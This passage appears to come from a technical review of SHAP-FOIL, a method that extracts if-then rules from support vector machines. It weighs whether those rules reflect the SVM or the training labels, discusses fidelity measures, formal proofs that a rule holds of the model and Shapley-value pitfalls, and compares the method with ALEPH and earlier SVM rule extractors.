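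Even with interventional Shapley values, a clause can include features the model doesn't use. SHAP-FOIL adds literals until the clause is pure enough, and its pseudocode sets no minimum attribution. If the model is f = x₁ and the literal for x₁ doesn't make the clause pure enough, SHAP-FOIL next adds a literal for x₂, whose attribution is exactly 0. Rejecting features with zero or negligible attribution would fix this, but it would also lose some clauses that now pass.

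If `male(X)` had appeared in no clause, that would have been only weak evidence that the SVM ignored the sex column. The SVM could also score men and women differently through other features that differ between them. Interventional values would attribute this difference to those features, not to sex, so an auditor looking for indirect discrimination would need observational or causal values, or a direct comparison of the SVM's outputs for men and women.

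## Do the finished rules agree with the model or with the training labels?

Shapley values of any kind only set the order in which SHAP-FOIL adds features to a clause. The true labels of the training cases determine whether the clause enters the rule set. The rules can therefore match the labels better than they match the SVM they are meant to explain.

### Where the model enters and where the labels do

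The algorithm draws on the trained SVM, the true labels and the values in the patients' records:

| Decision | Source |
|---|---|
| Which training points are support vectors | SVM |
| Which support vectors can start a clause | true labels and SVM predictions |
| Which cases belong to a support vector | SVM, through the similarity score |
| Which feature comes next | SVM, through the Shapley values |
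| Which value a yes/no literal requires | the support vector's own record |
| Where an interval starts and ends | the records of the assigned cases |
| When to stop adding literals | true labels |
| Whether the clause enters the rule set | true labels |

The SVM learned from the labels, so the labels also indirectly influence every row that mentions the SVM. But SHAP-FOIL never checks a clause against the SVM's predictions for the patients the clause covers. It almost certainly uses the true labels, because Shakerin and Gupta describe replacing them with the SVM's predictions as a separate approach.

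Two invented clauses show the consequence when Θ is 0.85:

| Clause | Patients covered | Have the disease | SVM predicts disease | Purity | Agreement with the SVM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | fails |
| B | 20 | 18 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | passes |

If the SVM predicts disease for nobody else, clause A matches its predictions exactly, with a fidelity of 1.0. Clause A still fails because the SVM is wrong about eight of the 20 patients. Clause B passes even though it differs from the SVM on half of the patients it covers.

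SHAP-FOIL adds literals to a clause until its purity is high enough, so it wouldn't discard clause A at once. Suppose the next literal excludes seven of the eight healthy patients. The clause then covers 13 patients, 12 of whom have the disease, and passes with a purity of 0.92. The seven excluded patients are false alarms of the SVM, and the clause no longer covers them. Support vectors that are false alarms can't start a clause either.

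Using the training labels also hides the SVM's false negatives. A diseased patient whom the SVM classifies as healthy still raises the purity of a clause that covers them, which favors covering that patient. Someone reading the rules to find the SVM's errors would see a version of the model with some of those errors corrected.

### Why the F1 score doesn't measure fidelity here

To measure fidelity, Shakerin and Gupta use the F1 score, which combines precision (the purity of the whole rule set) and recall (the share of positive cases that the rules cover):

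$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of positive cases that the rules cover, FP the number of negative cases they cover, and FN the number of positive cases they leave out. F1 measures how well the rules diagnose if "positive" means that the patient has the disease, and fidelity if it means that the SVM predicts the disease. Suppose clause A were the whole rule set, and no patient outside it had the disease or was predicted to have it. Its F1 would be 24/32, or 0.75, against the labels and 1.00 against the SVM.

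*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists F1 among the standard measures for comparing a simple model's outputs with a black box's. It also cites work that calls a score "fidelity" when the reference is the true labels. Most definitions of fidelity are stricter. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), another review, uses the term only for comparisons with the network's predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues use F1 only to score predictions of the observed outcome, and they count disagreements with the random forest separately.

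Shakerin and Gupta's F1 scores measure agreement with the labels in the data, not with the SVM's predictions. Their results table gives the SVM an F1 of 0.80 on the heart-disease data, but it would score 1.00 if it were compared with its own predictions. Similarly, if F1 measured fidelity to the SVM, Aleph, a rule learner that never uses the SVM, would explain it better than SHAP-FOIL does on the voting data, where Aleph scores 0.95 and SHAP-FOIL 0.93.

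The F1 scores of the SVMs and the rules may not be comparable. For the SVMs, recall equals accuracy on seven of the eight data sets, which always happens when software averages recall over both classes in proportion to their size. For the rules, recall equals accuracy on only two data sets, which suggests that their recall refers to the positive class alone. Accuracy has only one definition, so it is a safer basis for comparison.

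### What the accuracies reveal about agreement

Although the paper reports no fidelity, the accuracies of the SVM and the rules limit what it can be. Let the SVM be right on a share a of the test cases and the rules on a share b of the same cases. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If both are right on a share r, both are wrong on 1 − a − b + r, and

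$$\text{agreement}=1-a-b+2r$$

The overlap r can't exceed the smaller of a and b, which gives the upper limit. It also can't be less than a + b − 1, or less than 0, which gives the lower one:

$$|a+b-1|\ \le\ \text{agreement}\ \le\ 1-|a-b|$$

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use limits of this kind to compare the errors of neural networks with those of people. They also calculate the agreement to expect if the two make their errors independently, which is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Applied to the accuracies that Shakerin and Gupta report, the formulas give:

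| Data set | SVM accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible agreement | Agreement if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67–0.99 | 0.72 |
| breast cancer | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91–0.99 | 0.91 |
| ecoli | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.86 |
| kidney disease | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.96 |
| voting | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85–0.97 | 0.86 |
| autism | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ionosphere | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.84–0.96 | 0.85 |
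| heart disease | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.74 |

The width of each range is twice the error rate of the more accurate classifier. On the autism data the SVM makes no errors, so its agreement with the rules must equal the rules' accuracy of 0.94. On the credit data the two accuracies are nearly equal, but the rules could match the SVM on almost every applicant or, if the two never make the same mistake, disagree with it on a third of them.

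High agreement can also be uninformative. Given their accuracies, the rules for kidney disease and the SVM must agree on at least 96% of cases, but two unrelated classifiers with the same accuracies would agree about as often. Only the cases the SVM gets wrong can show whether the rules reproduce the SVM or predict the diagnosis independently, and this data set has very few of them.

Heart disease is the only data set on which the rules are more accurate than the SVM. If the scores cover all 303 patients, the SVM misclassifies roughly 61 of them and the rules about 30. The six rule clauses can therefore reproduce at most half of the SVM's mistakes, and they correctly classify at least about 30 patients whom the SVM gets wrong.

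Geirhos and colleagues measure shared errors with a score, κ, that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for perfect agreement. κ can't exceed (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.62, for the heart-disease rules. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) proves that, in general, κ can't be high for two classifiers with very different accuracies.

The accuracies are given to two decimals, so the limits of these ranges could each be off by up to 0.01, and the agreement on the autism data could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.95. The ranges also hold only if the SVM and the rules were tested on the same cases. Shakerin and Gupta don't describe their test sets, but their scores look like averages over several. On the autism data, for example, the rules' precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.86 would give an F1 of about 0.90 in a single test, but the paper reports 0.88. Averaging doesn't invalidate the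 limits if both classifiers were tested on the same sets each time.

If the rules were scored on training cases and the SVM on new ones, comparing their ranges would be meaningless. This mismatch could also explain the heart-disease result, since rules tend to look more accurate on the cases used to produce them.

Another explanation is that the label test lets the rules correct the SVM. Maszczyk, Kozielski and Sikora (2022), in *Rule-based approximation of black-box classifiers for tabular data*, trained rules on a model's predictions instead of the labels. In their comparison with XGBoost, which builds ensembles of decision trees, the rules never had higher balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) than the model. But Zhou cites several studies in which extracted rules generalized better than the neural network they came from.

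### Rules that replace the model

None of this is a defect for someone who wants to diagnose heart disease. Zhou's two aims for rule extraction, replacing a model and understanding it, need different tests, and a replacement should be judged on accuracy. The heart-disease rules look like a success by that standard, since they are ten points more accurate than the SVM, and they have only six clauses to read. On the other data sets the rules lose between one and seven points of accuracy, which may be acceptable because people can read them.

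The label test is also the right one for this aim. Clause A would send eight healthy people out of 20 for treatment, so SHAP-FOIL is right to reject it. The support vectors and Shapley values then only guide the search for good rules, and nobody needs the SVM after that.

Fidelity would be a poor target for rules meant to replace the model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple models to the outputs of neural networks that predict numbers. Some of these simple models matched the network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. They had copied most of the network's behaviour, but not the part that made it more accurate than simpler models.

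Shakerin and Gupta present SHAP-FOIL as a better way to learn rules and also conclude that the rules capture the SVM's underlying logic. The accuracies can support only the first claim. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that there is no coherent halfway point between building a new model and explaining an existing one. If a hospital kept the SVM and gave its doctors the six clauses as an explanation, the clauses could hide many of the SVM's mistakes from the doctors.

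Bonasera and Carrizosa observe in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) that earlier work on extracting rules from ensembles compares methods by predictive performance and neglects fidelity to the ensemble. *NN2Rules* (2022), by contrast, converts a neural network into a complete list of rules that always agrees with it, so the list has exactly the network's accuracy. On six of the eight data sets, the accuracy of SHAP-FOIL's rules differs from the SVM's by more than rounding could explain, so those rules can't be a complete copy of the SVM.

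Using labels to select rules doesn't necessarily make fidelity low, though. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested inTrees, which, like SHAP-FOIL, selects rules using labels. It takes its candidate rules from a random forest but calculates their errors from the observed outcomes. Across 39 classification data sets, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest, ahead of decision trees trained on the forest's own predictions. SHAP-FOIL's actual agreement with its SVMs could therefore be near the top of the possible ranges.

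### Agreement for different reasons

High agreement still wouldn't show that the rules and the SVM use the same features. In one of Mairhöfer and colleagues' simulations, on recognizing digits from noisy data, an ordinary decision tree that had learned from the labels alone came closest to the forest's predictions.

Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement between two models' predictions, from internal fidelity, which is agreement between their ways of reaching them. A common measure of internal fidelity is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the two models. Suppose the SVM ranks thallium result first, followed by chest pain, coloured vessels and age, and the rules swap chest pain and coloured vessels. Five of the six pairs of features are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation,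 is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

*ReasonX* (2026) compares two decision trees, one trained on data about people's incomes and the other on the predictions of an XGBoost model trained for the same task. The second tree agreed with XGBoost on 92.1% of held-out cases. For one person, both trees correctly predicted a high income using capital gains, but the first tree also used age, while the second also used education. A reader who took the first tree as an explanation of XGBoost would have looked at the wrong feature.

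*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of language models, also finds that matching predictions don't imply matching attributions. Maszczyk and colleagues had a more encouraging result for tabular data. On most data sets, a model and the rules trained on its predictions shared at least two of their top three SHAP features.

SHAP-FOIL takes its features directly from the SVM's Shapley values, which gives it an advantage here but also means that a high rank correlation would be weak evidence in its favour. Comparing the rules with the ranking that supplied their features partly checks that the software worked. It can't reveal a poor choice of background data, for example, because the same background would have shaped both the rules and the ranking.

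A better check would be to take each patient whom a clause covers, change one feature until its literal fails, and see whether the rule set's prediction and the SVM's prediction change together. If the rules switch from disease to healthy when a patient's age is changed to 53, the SVM should switch at about the same age. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies a similar principle to neural networks for tabular data. A candidate rule must match the network's graded outputs, its accuracy and its predictions on individual cases. It must also pass a test in which the researchers intervene on the network, which excludes rules that match the network only without intervention.

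### Learning from the model's predictions

For people who want to understand the SVM, the simplest proposed change to SHAP-FOIL is to replace each training label with the SVM's prediction before the rule search begins. Purity would then measure agreement with the SVM, so clause A would pass with a score of 1.00 and clause B would fail with 0.50.

Shakerin and Gupta object that rule learners that use relabelled data get stuck in the same local optima as FOIL. Their objection applies to greedy search rather than relabelling, so SHAP-FOIL could keep its own search and change only the labels it uses to test clauses.

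Relabelling should not apply to the similarity score, which contains the label y_i used to train the SVM, because changing that label would change the SVM's decision function. A support vector labelled "healthy" that the SVM classifies as diseased could then start a clause under relabelling, but with an RBF kernel all its similarity scores are negative, so it attracts no cases as long as any support vector with a positive label remains. Clauses for the false alarms around it would have to start from other support vectors.

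Maszczyk and colleagues' results give an idea of what relabelling can achieve with an ordinary rule learner. They tested it on 29 data sets with three different measures of rule quality. These are the averages for SVMs:

| Quality measure | Number of rules | Agreement on training cases | Agreement on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 18.7 | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| C2 | 30.4 | 97.8% | 93.5% |
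| Precision | 67.1 | 98.9% | 93.8% |

SVMs were easier to approximate than the neural networks, random forests and XGBoost models in the same study. But the rule sets are much longer than the six clauses for heart disease, and going from 30 rules to 67 raised agreement on the test cases by only 0.3 percentage points. Agreement was also lower on test cases than on training cases, so fidelity, like accuracy, should be measured on held-out data.

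Relabelling has no effect if the SVM fits the training data perfectly, because its predictions then match the labels. The SVM may still make strange predictions between the training points, and only new inputs can reveal them. The second change is therefore to create synthetic patients and classify them with the SVM. Shakerin and Gupta suggest this for sparse regions, mainly to improve accuracy on new cases. It would be even more useful for fidelity, because synthetic patients can cover a clause's whole rectangle, including corners that contain no real patients.

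The synthetic patients should be plausible, so each categorical feature must have exactly one value, and combinations such as old age with a very high heart rate should stay rare. A few hundred queries per clause give a fairly precise result. If the SVM agrees with a clause on all of 300 randomly drawn patients, the true rate of disagreement among such patients is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, though this does not prove that the clause always holds.

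### Planting an error

The most decisive test would be to plant a known error in the SVM and check whether the rules reproduce it. An SVM's natural errors are often too scattered for a short rule to describe, but a planted error can follow a rule, which a faithful explanation should then contain.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) provides a template. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke, made 24 copies with one flaw planted in each, and mixed them with the eight originals. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, others reversed the effect of a risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then audited every model three times, seeing only the model's predictions. A program judged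 its reports by rules fixed beforehand. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies.

They planted each flaw by adding a function to the model's output. That wouldn't suit SHAP-FOIL, because it would leave the support vectors and their weights unchanged. The error has to enter through training. A version for the heart-disease data could work like this:

1. Choose a subgroup of about 30 patients who are nearly all healthy, and change their training labels to "disease".
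2. Train an SVM on the changed labels, and confirm that it predicts disease for most of the subgroup.
3. Run SHAP-FOIL on this SVM, but give it the original labels for choosing support vectors and testing clauses.
4. Check whether any clause describes the subgroup.

The third step is essential because if SHAP-FOIL were given the changed labels, it could reproduce the error from them alone, as FOIL could without any SVM.

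The planted error should also be a false alarm, because the rules can match it only if they have a clause that predicts disease for people who don't have it. If the SVM instead misclassified a diseased subgroup as healthy, the rules could match that error by having no clause for the subgroup.

The published algorithm should fail this test. Suppose 27 of the 30 patients are healthy, but the SVM predicts disease for 28. A clause that covers only these 30 patients has a purity of 3/30, or 0.10, on the original labels, so SHAP-FOIL rejects it. With the SVM's predictions as labels, the purity is 28/30, or 0.93, and the clause can pass. If the published version did reproduce the SVM's error, the audit of its steps would have overestimated the effect of the labels.

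Liu and Yang's results also suggest precautions for a trial of SHAP-FOIL. Their three runs on each model always agreed about whether the flaw was there, so the 72 runs amounted to only 24 independent tests. The trial would therefore need many SVMs with different planted errors, not many runs on one. The only flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed effects, so the errors should vary in size. 60% of the reported problems that a program could check failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance, although many of the problems that failed were real but small. The trial would also need SVMs without a planted error as controls, because a method that produces enough rules may describe the right subgroup by luck.

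The scoring should cover the form of the rule as well as the patients it selects. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted known rules in language models and compared two extraction methods, one of which used SHAP values to guide its search. The top-ranked rules of both methods picked out the planted cases about equally well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.75. But the SHAP-guided method's top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one 57% of the time, compared with 31% for the other method.

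## Can a rule be proved to hold of the model?

Even if the SVM agrees with a clause on every patient in a test set, it may disagree on the next one. A proof would rule this out for everyone the clause describes. Research on formal explanation sets this standard, usually for a model's prediction on a single input. A set of feature values is sufficient if fixing them guarantees the same prediction whatever the other features are. If v is the input, S the set of fixed features and M(x) the class that the model predicts for x, then S is sufficient when

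$$x_S=v_S\ \Rightarrow\ M(x)=M(v)\qquad\text{for every possible input } x$$

A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its features would break the guarantee. Many papers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for it.

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, gives an example with four yes/no features. A decision tree predicts 1 if x₁ = 0 and at least one of x₂ and x₄ is 1, or if x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1. For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the values of x₁, x₂ and x₄ are sufficient for the prediction but not minimal, because x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1 already guarantee it. The values x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 also guarantee it, so one input can have several minimal sufficient sets. These sets can differ in size, so *Concisely Explaining the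 Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest.

A weaker version of the guarantee has to hold only on a sample of inputs. Marques-Silva gives an example with seven inputs, where the one to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1). On this sample x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are sufficient, but only because no other input has both values. A SHAP-FOIL clause has the same weakness if it covers few training cases, and SHAP-FOIL doesn't even compare those cases with the SVM's predictions.

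### A check for an SVM

A clause describes a region of inputs, so it holds of the SVM if the decision value f(x) is positive everywhere in that region. This is easy to check for a linear SVM by setting each feature to the end of its allowed range that gives the lower f(x), then computing f(x). The clause holds if the result is positive, but if it is negative, those feature values are a counterexample.

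The size of a weight alone doesn't show which features a proof needs. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (2024) describes a linear SVM with two features, the second with the larger weight. For one input, the first feature's value is enough to guarantee the prediction, but the second's isn't. The first feature must have been able to move farther in the direction that lowers the output.

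With an RBF kernel, each support vector's term depends on its distance from x, and that distance has limits within the region. Suppose the clause restricts feature j to the range from l_j to u_j. The nearest and farthest squared distances from support vector x_i to the region are

$$n_i^2=\sum_j \max(l_j-x_{ij},\ x_{ij}-u_j,\ 0)^2\qquad r_i^2=\sum_j \max(|x_{ij}-l_j|,\ |x_{ij}-u_j|)^2$$

Everywhere in the region, the kernel value therefore lies between exp(−γr_i²) and exp(−γn_i²). To find a value that f(x) can't fall below, take each positive support vector at its farthest and each negative one at its nearest:

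$$L=\sum_{y_i=+1}\alpha_i e^{-\gamma r_i^2}\;-\sum_{y_i=-1}\alpha_i e^{-\gamma n_i^2}\;+\;b$$

If L is above zero, the SVM predicts the positive class for every input that the clause covers. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) uses bounds of this kind to prove that small changes to an input can't alter an SVM's prediction. A clause usually covers a much larger region than those small changes do, which makes the proof harder.

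Take an SVM with one feature, a positive support vector at 0 and a negative one at 2. Both weights and γ are 1, and b is 0. The check gives these results for three possible intervals:

| Interval in the clause | Smallest positive term | Largest negative term | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.105 | 0.673 |
| −2 to 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.105 | −0.087 |
| −2 to −0.5 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

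The first clause passes. At worst, a patient is 0.5 from the positive support vector and 1.5 from the negative one, and the output is still 0.673.

The second clause is true but fails the check. Every value below 1 is closer to the positive support vector than to the negative one, so f(x) is positive throughout the interval. L is still negative because it combines the positive term at −2, where it is smallest, with the negative term at 0.5, where it is largest, although no patient can have both values. A negative L is therefore not enough to disprove a clause, which requires an input that the clause covers and the SVM classifies as negative.

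Splitting the interval solves the problem here. The parts from −2 to −0.5 and from −0.5 to 0.5 both pass, which proves the clause for the whole interval.

Ranzato and Zanella call this loss of precision the dependency problem, and they reduce it by tracking which inputs each term depends on. In their example, an SVM with a polynomial kernel classifies a point as positive, and each of the point's two features may change by up to 1. Simple interval bounds give an output range of −9.2 to 12.7, which includes negative values and so can't rule out a change in the prediction. Tracking the inputs narrows the range to between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the prediction can't change. A similar calculation, which bounds dot products instead of distances, could test the heart-disease clauses because their SVM also has a polynomial kernel.

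Rounding errors could also make L come out positive when its true value is just below zero. Ranzato and Zanella describe how to prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

### Features that the clause doesn't mention

The distances depend on all the features, including those the clause leaves out. If such a feature has no limits, a patient could be arbitrarily far from every support vector, which would make all the kernel values close to 0 and the output close to b. If b is negative, every clause that leaves a feature unlimited is false for some extreme input.

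The check therefore needs a domain for each feature, such as 0 to 120 for age. Yes/no features can only be 0 or 1, and a categorical feature should take one category at a time, so that the check excludes patients with two types of chest pain. The proof holds only within these limits, so anyone who publishes it should state them.

Even with sensible limits, short clauses are hard to prove. Each heart-disease clause mentions only three of the 13 features. Suppose the ten unmentioned features are scaled from 0 to 1 in an RBF SVM with γ = 0.5. If a positive support vector is at one end of every range, a patient can be a squared distance of 10 from it on those features alone, which multiplies the vector's smallest possible term by e^(−5), about 0.007. The largest possible negative terms don't shrink, because a patient could share a negative support vector's values on all ten features.

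SHAP-FOIL could add literals until L is above zero instead of stopping at Θ. Its clauses would then provably match the SVM's predictions, but they would probably be much longer. They could also be wrong about who has the disease, since the proof concerns only the SVM.

### Shapley values and guarantees

A clause meant to guarantee the SVM's prediction should start with features that help guarantee it. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* that standard SHAP scores can point to the wrong features. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

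Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes/no features. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees the output of 1, so only the first feature is relevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the values are:

| Known features | Expected output |
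|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

Learning x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if x₂ is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if x₂ is known. The two effects cancel, so the relevant feature, x₁, gets a Shapley value of 0. The irrelevant feature, x₂, gets ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25. A method that added literals in decreasing order of Shapley value would start with x₂ = 1, which still allows an output of either 1 or 1.5.

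Correlation can't explain this result, because the features are independent and so the interventional and observational values are the same. But the background does matter. If x₂ were 1 in 90% of the background rows and x₁ in half of them, the values would be −0.2 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂. The relevant feature, x₁, would then rank first by absolute value but last by signed value, and Shakerin and Gupta don't make clear which ranking SHAP-FOIL uses.

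Marques-Silva also counted how often such problems occur across all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features, again with every input equally likely. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9% of them, an irrelevant feature ranked above all the others for at least one input. Across all 16 inputs of every function, this worst case arose in only 1,664 of 1,048,576 cases, or 0.16%. The problem is therefore not confined to a few odd examples, but these counts can't be used to estimate how often it would affect SHAP-FOIL, because most of the functions look nothing like a trained SVM.

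Smoothness doesn't prevent the problem either. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model with the same fault and cite work arguing that it can also occur in differentiable models, which include SVMs with an RBF kernel.

How serious this is depends on what the attribution is used for. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs a classifier that can predict 1 only if a certain feature is 1. For an input where that feature is 1 but the prediction is 0, the feature is irrelevant, because fixing it does nothing to guarantee a 0, yet its SHAP score is positive. The score is reasonable as a measure of how far the feature moves the expected output, since a 1 here makes a prediction of 1 more likely, and is misleading only if read as a contribution to a guarantee. SHAP-FOIL comes close to reading scores that way, because it uses them to choose the conditions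 of an if-then rule.

Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function, so they change it and keep the Shapley formula. Their v(S) is 1 if the feature set S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example, v(no features) = 0, v(x₁) = 1, v(x₂) = 0 and v(both) = 1, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

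Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these scores by sampling. For complex models it also tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so those scores aren't based on proofs about the whole model. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, measuring the overlap between the top features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.00 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris data, though they conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated. The comparison didn't include SVMs, and a low overlap doesn't show by itself which ranking would produce better rules.

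### Excluding impossible combinations

One weakness of formal explanations is that they must hold even for combinations of feature values that never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) address this in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* by learning rules about the features from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". An explanation then has to hold only for inputs that obey all these rules.

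Using the rules makes the explanations much shorter. On the adult data set, which is about people's incomes, the smallest sufficient set for a boosted-tree model had 5.0 features on average without the rules and 2.8 with them. For a binarized neural network, whose weights and activations take only two values, the average fell from 7.5 to 3.0. In the most extreme case across all the data sets, a set of 17 features shrank to two.

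Yu and colleagues then tested three popular explainers that give no guarantees. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs near one input, both assign weights to features. For these two, Yu and colleagues took all the features whose weights supported the prediction and checked whether fixing them guaranteed it. Anchors directly produces a short rule meant to hold for most similar inputs. These are the shares of explanations that were correct, averaged over 62 versions of 24 data sets:

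| Explainer | Model | Correct when every combination counts | Correct when impossible ones don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | decision lists | 6% | 31% |
| LIME | boosted trees | 38% | 61% |
| LIME | neural networks | 8% | 48% |
| SHAP | decision lists | 49% | 92% |
| SHAP | boosted trees | 73% | 94% |
| SHAP | neural networks | 59% | 95% |
| Anchors | decision lists | 24% | 74% |
| Anchors | boosted trees | 14% | 73% |
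| Anchors | neural networks | 7% | 70% |

Many explanations that looked wrong therefore failed only on inputs that the learned rules exclude. SHAP did best, but its result doesn't carry over to SHAP-FOIL, which stops after the first few features. Most correct SHAP explanations contained more features than they needed, and fixing more features makes a guarantee easier to achieve.

The learned rules can also exclude real people. On average, a rule held for about 99% of new cases, but there were nearly 2,000 rules per data set, and the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who breaks even one. There were only 303 heart patients to learn from, so it would be safer to use only rules that are true by definition, such as each patient having exactly one type of chest pain.

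Such rules can also bring correlations in the data back into the explanation. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model predicts 1 if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1, and the rules require a and b to be 1 whenever c is 0. Then c = 0 alone guarantees a prediction of 1, although with a and b held fixed, changing c from 1 to 0 can never raise the model's prediction. Observational Shapley values similarly credit a feature for what it reveals about others. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) adds that when such constraints apply, existing definitions can produce redundant explanations or exponentially many explanations, and proposes new definitions.

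### The cost of a proof

The computation needed depends heavily on the model. According to Marques-Silva, finding one minimal sufficient set is fast for decision trees, and usually practical for random forests and boosted trees even though it is hard in theory. The task is harder for neural networks, and methods for them scale only somewhat in practice.

On small models, a proof can take less time than an estimate. Yu and colleagues' method took an average of 0.2 seconds per explanation for their neural networks, compared with 183 seconds for SHAP, but the largest hidden layer in those networks had only 64 units. For boosted trees, SHAP was faster, taking 6 milliseconds compared with 80 for their method.

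The RBF check is fast for one region, since it needs only one distance for each support vector. Splitting the region makes the check slow, because halving the ranges of ten features produces 1,024 regions, all of which must pass.

Loose bounds can also leave unnecessary literals in a clause. If a clause passes the check but fails after a literal is removed, the literal may be necessary, or the bound may be too loose to prove the shorter clause. *FAME* (2026), a method for neural networks that also relies on bounds, has the same limitation. The feature sets it finds are always sufficient for the network but not necessarily minimal.

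## How do the rules compare with those of other methods?

The papers on SHAP-FOIL and related methods contain no proofs that the rules are true of the model. Their evaluations measure how accurate a method's rules are and how few it needs. On most data sets, SHAP-FOIL produced fewer and more accurate rules than ALEPH, an older rule learner, but the comparison doesn't show how much the support vectors contributed to the improvement.

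### Earlier extractors for SVMs

Other researchers had already built rules from support vectors. Barakat and Diederich class this approach as decompositional in *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*. In *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002) used support vectors in a method named SVM+Prototypes, which clusters each class's training points and puts an ellipsoid or a box around each cluster's centre. The support vector farthest from the centre helps set the region's size. If the region seems to overlap with another class, for example because it contains one of that class's support vectors, the method splits it and tries again.

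On the iris data, which has four measurements for each flower, the box rules had an average error of 4.7%, compared with 3% for the SVM. This is their rule for one of the three species:

| Feature | Range for *Iris versicolour* |
|---|---|
| sepal length | 4.42–7.13 |
| sepal width | 2.04–3.50 |
| petal length | 2.89–5.17 |
| petal width | 0.90–1.79 |

Like all of this method's rules, the rule mentions every feature. Shakerin and Gupta object that such rules become too complex when there are many features. A rule for heart disease would have 13 conditions, whereas each of SHAP-FOIL's has three. However, this method uses the support vectors to help determine where a box ends, while SHAP-FOIL takes the ends of its intervals from whichever patients it assigned to the group.

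*Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Barakat and Bradley, 2007) describes a closer forerunner, SQRex-SVM, which applies a form of sequential covering to the support vectors and tries features in order of how well they separate the classes. SHAP-FOIL orders features by their Shapley values instead. Shakerin and Gupta write that all earlier extractors treat the SVM as a black box, work only with certain kernels or produce rules that are too complex. They don't discuss SQRex-SVM, which doesn't obviously have any of these faults. Comparing the two methods would have shown whether Shapley values improve on a simpler way of ranking features.

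### SHAP-FOIL and ALEPH

Shakerin and Gupta chose ALEPH for their comparison instead. ALEPH learns logic programs directly from labelled examples. It picks one positive example, writes the most specific clause that describes it, and then searches for a more general clause that uses only some of the same literals. These are the results, with program size in lines:

| Data set | ALEPH accuracy | SHAP-FOIL accuracy | ALEPH size | SHAP-FOIL size |
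|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit | 0.78 | 0.83 | 30 | 22 |
| breast cancer | 0.93 | 0.95 | 20 | 5 |
| ecoli | 0.84 | 0.89 | 13 | 8 |
| kidney disease | 0.93 | 0.97 | 10 | 5 |
| voting | 0.95 | 0.91 | 7 | 5 |
| autism | 0.79 | 0.94 | 11 | 6 |
| ionosphere | 0.85 | 0.90 | 13 | 14 |
| heart disease | 0.78 | 0.90 | 13 | 6 |
| sonar | not reported | not reported | 10 | 6 |

SHAP-FOIL was more accurate than ALEPH on seven of the eight data sets with scores. Its biggest lead was on the autism data set, where ALEPH's rules found only 43% of the positive cases.

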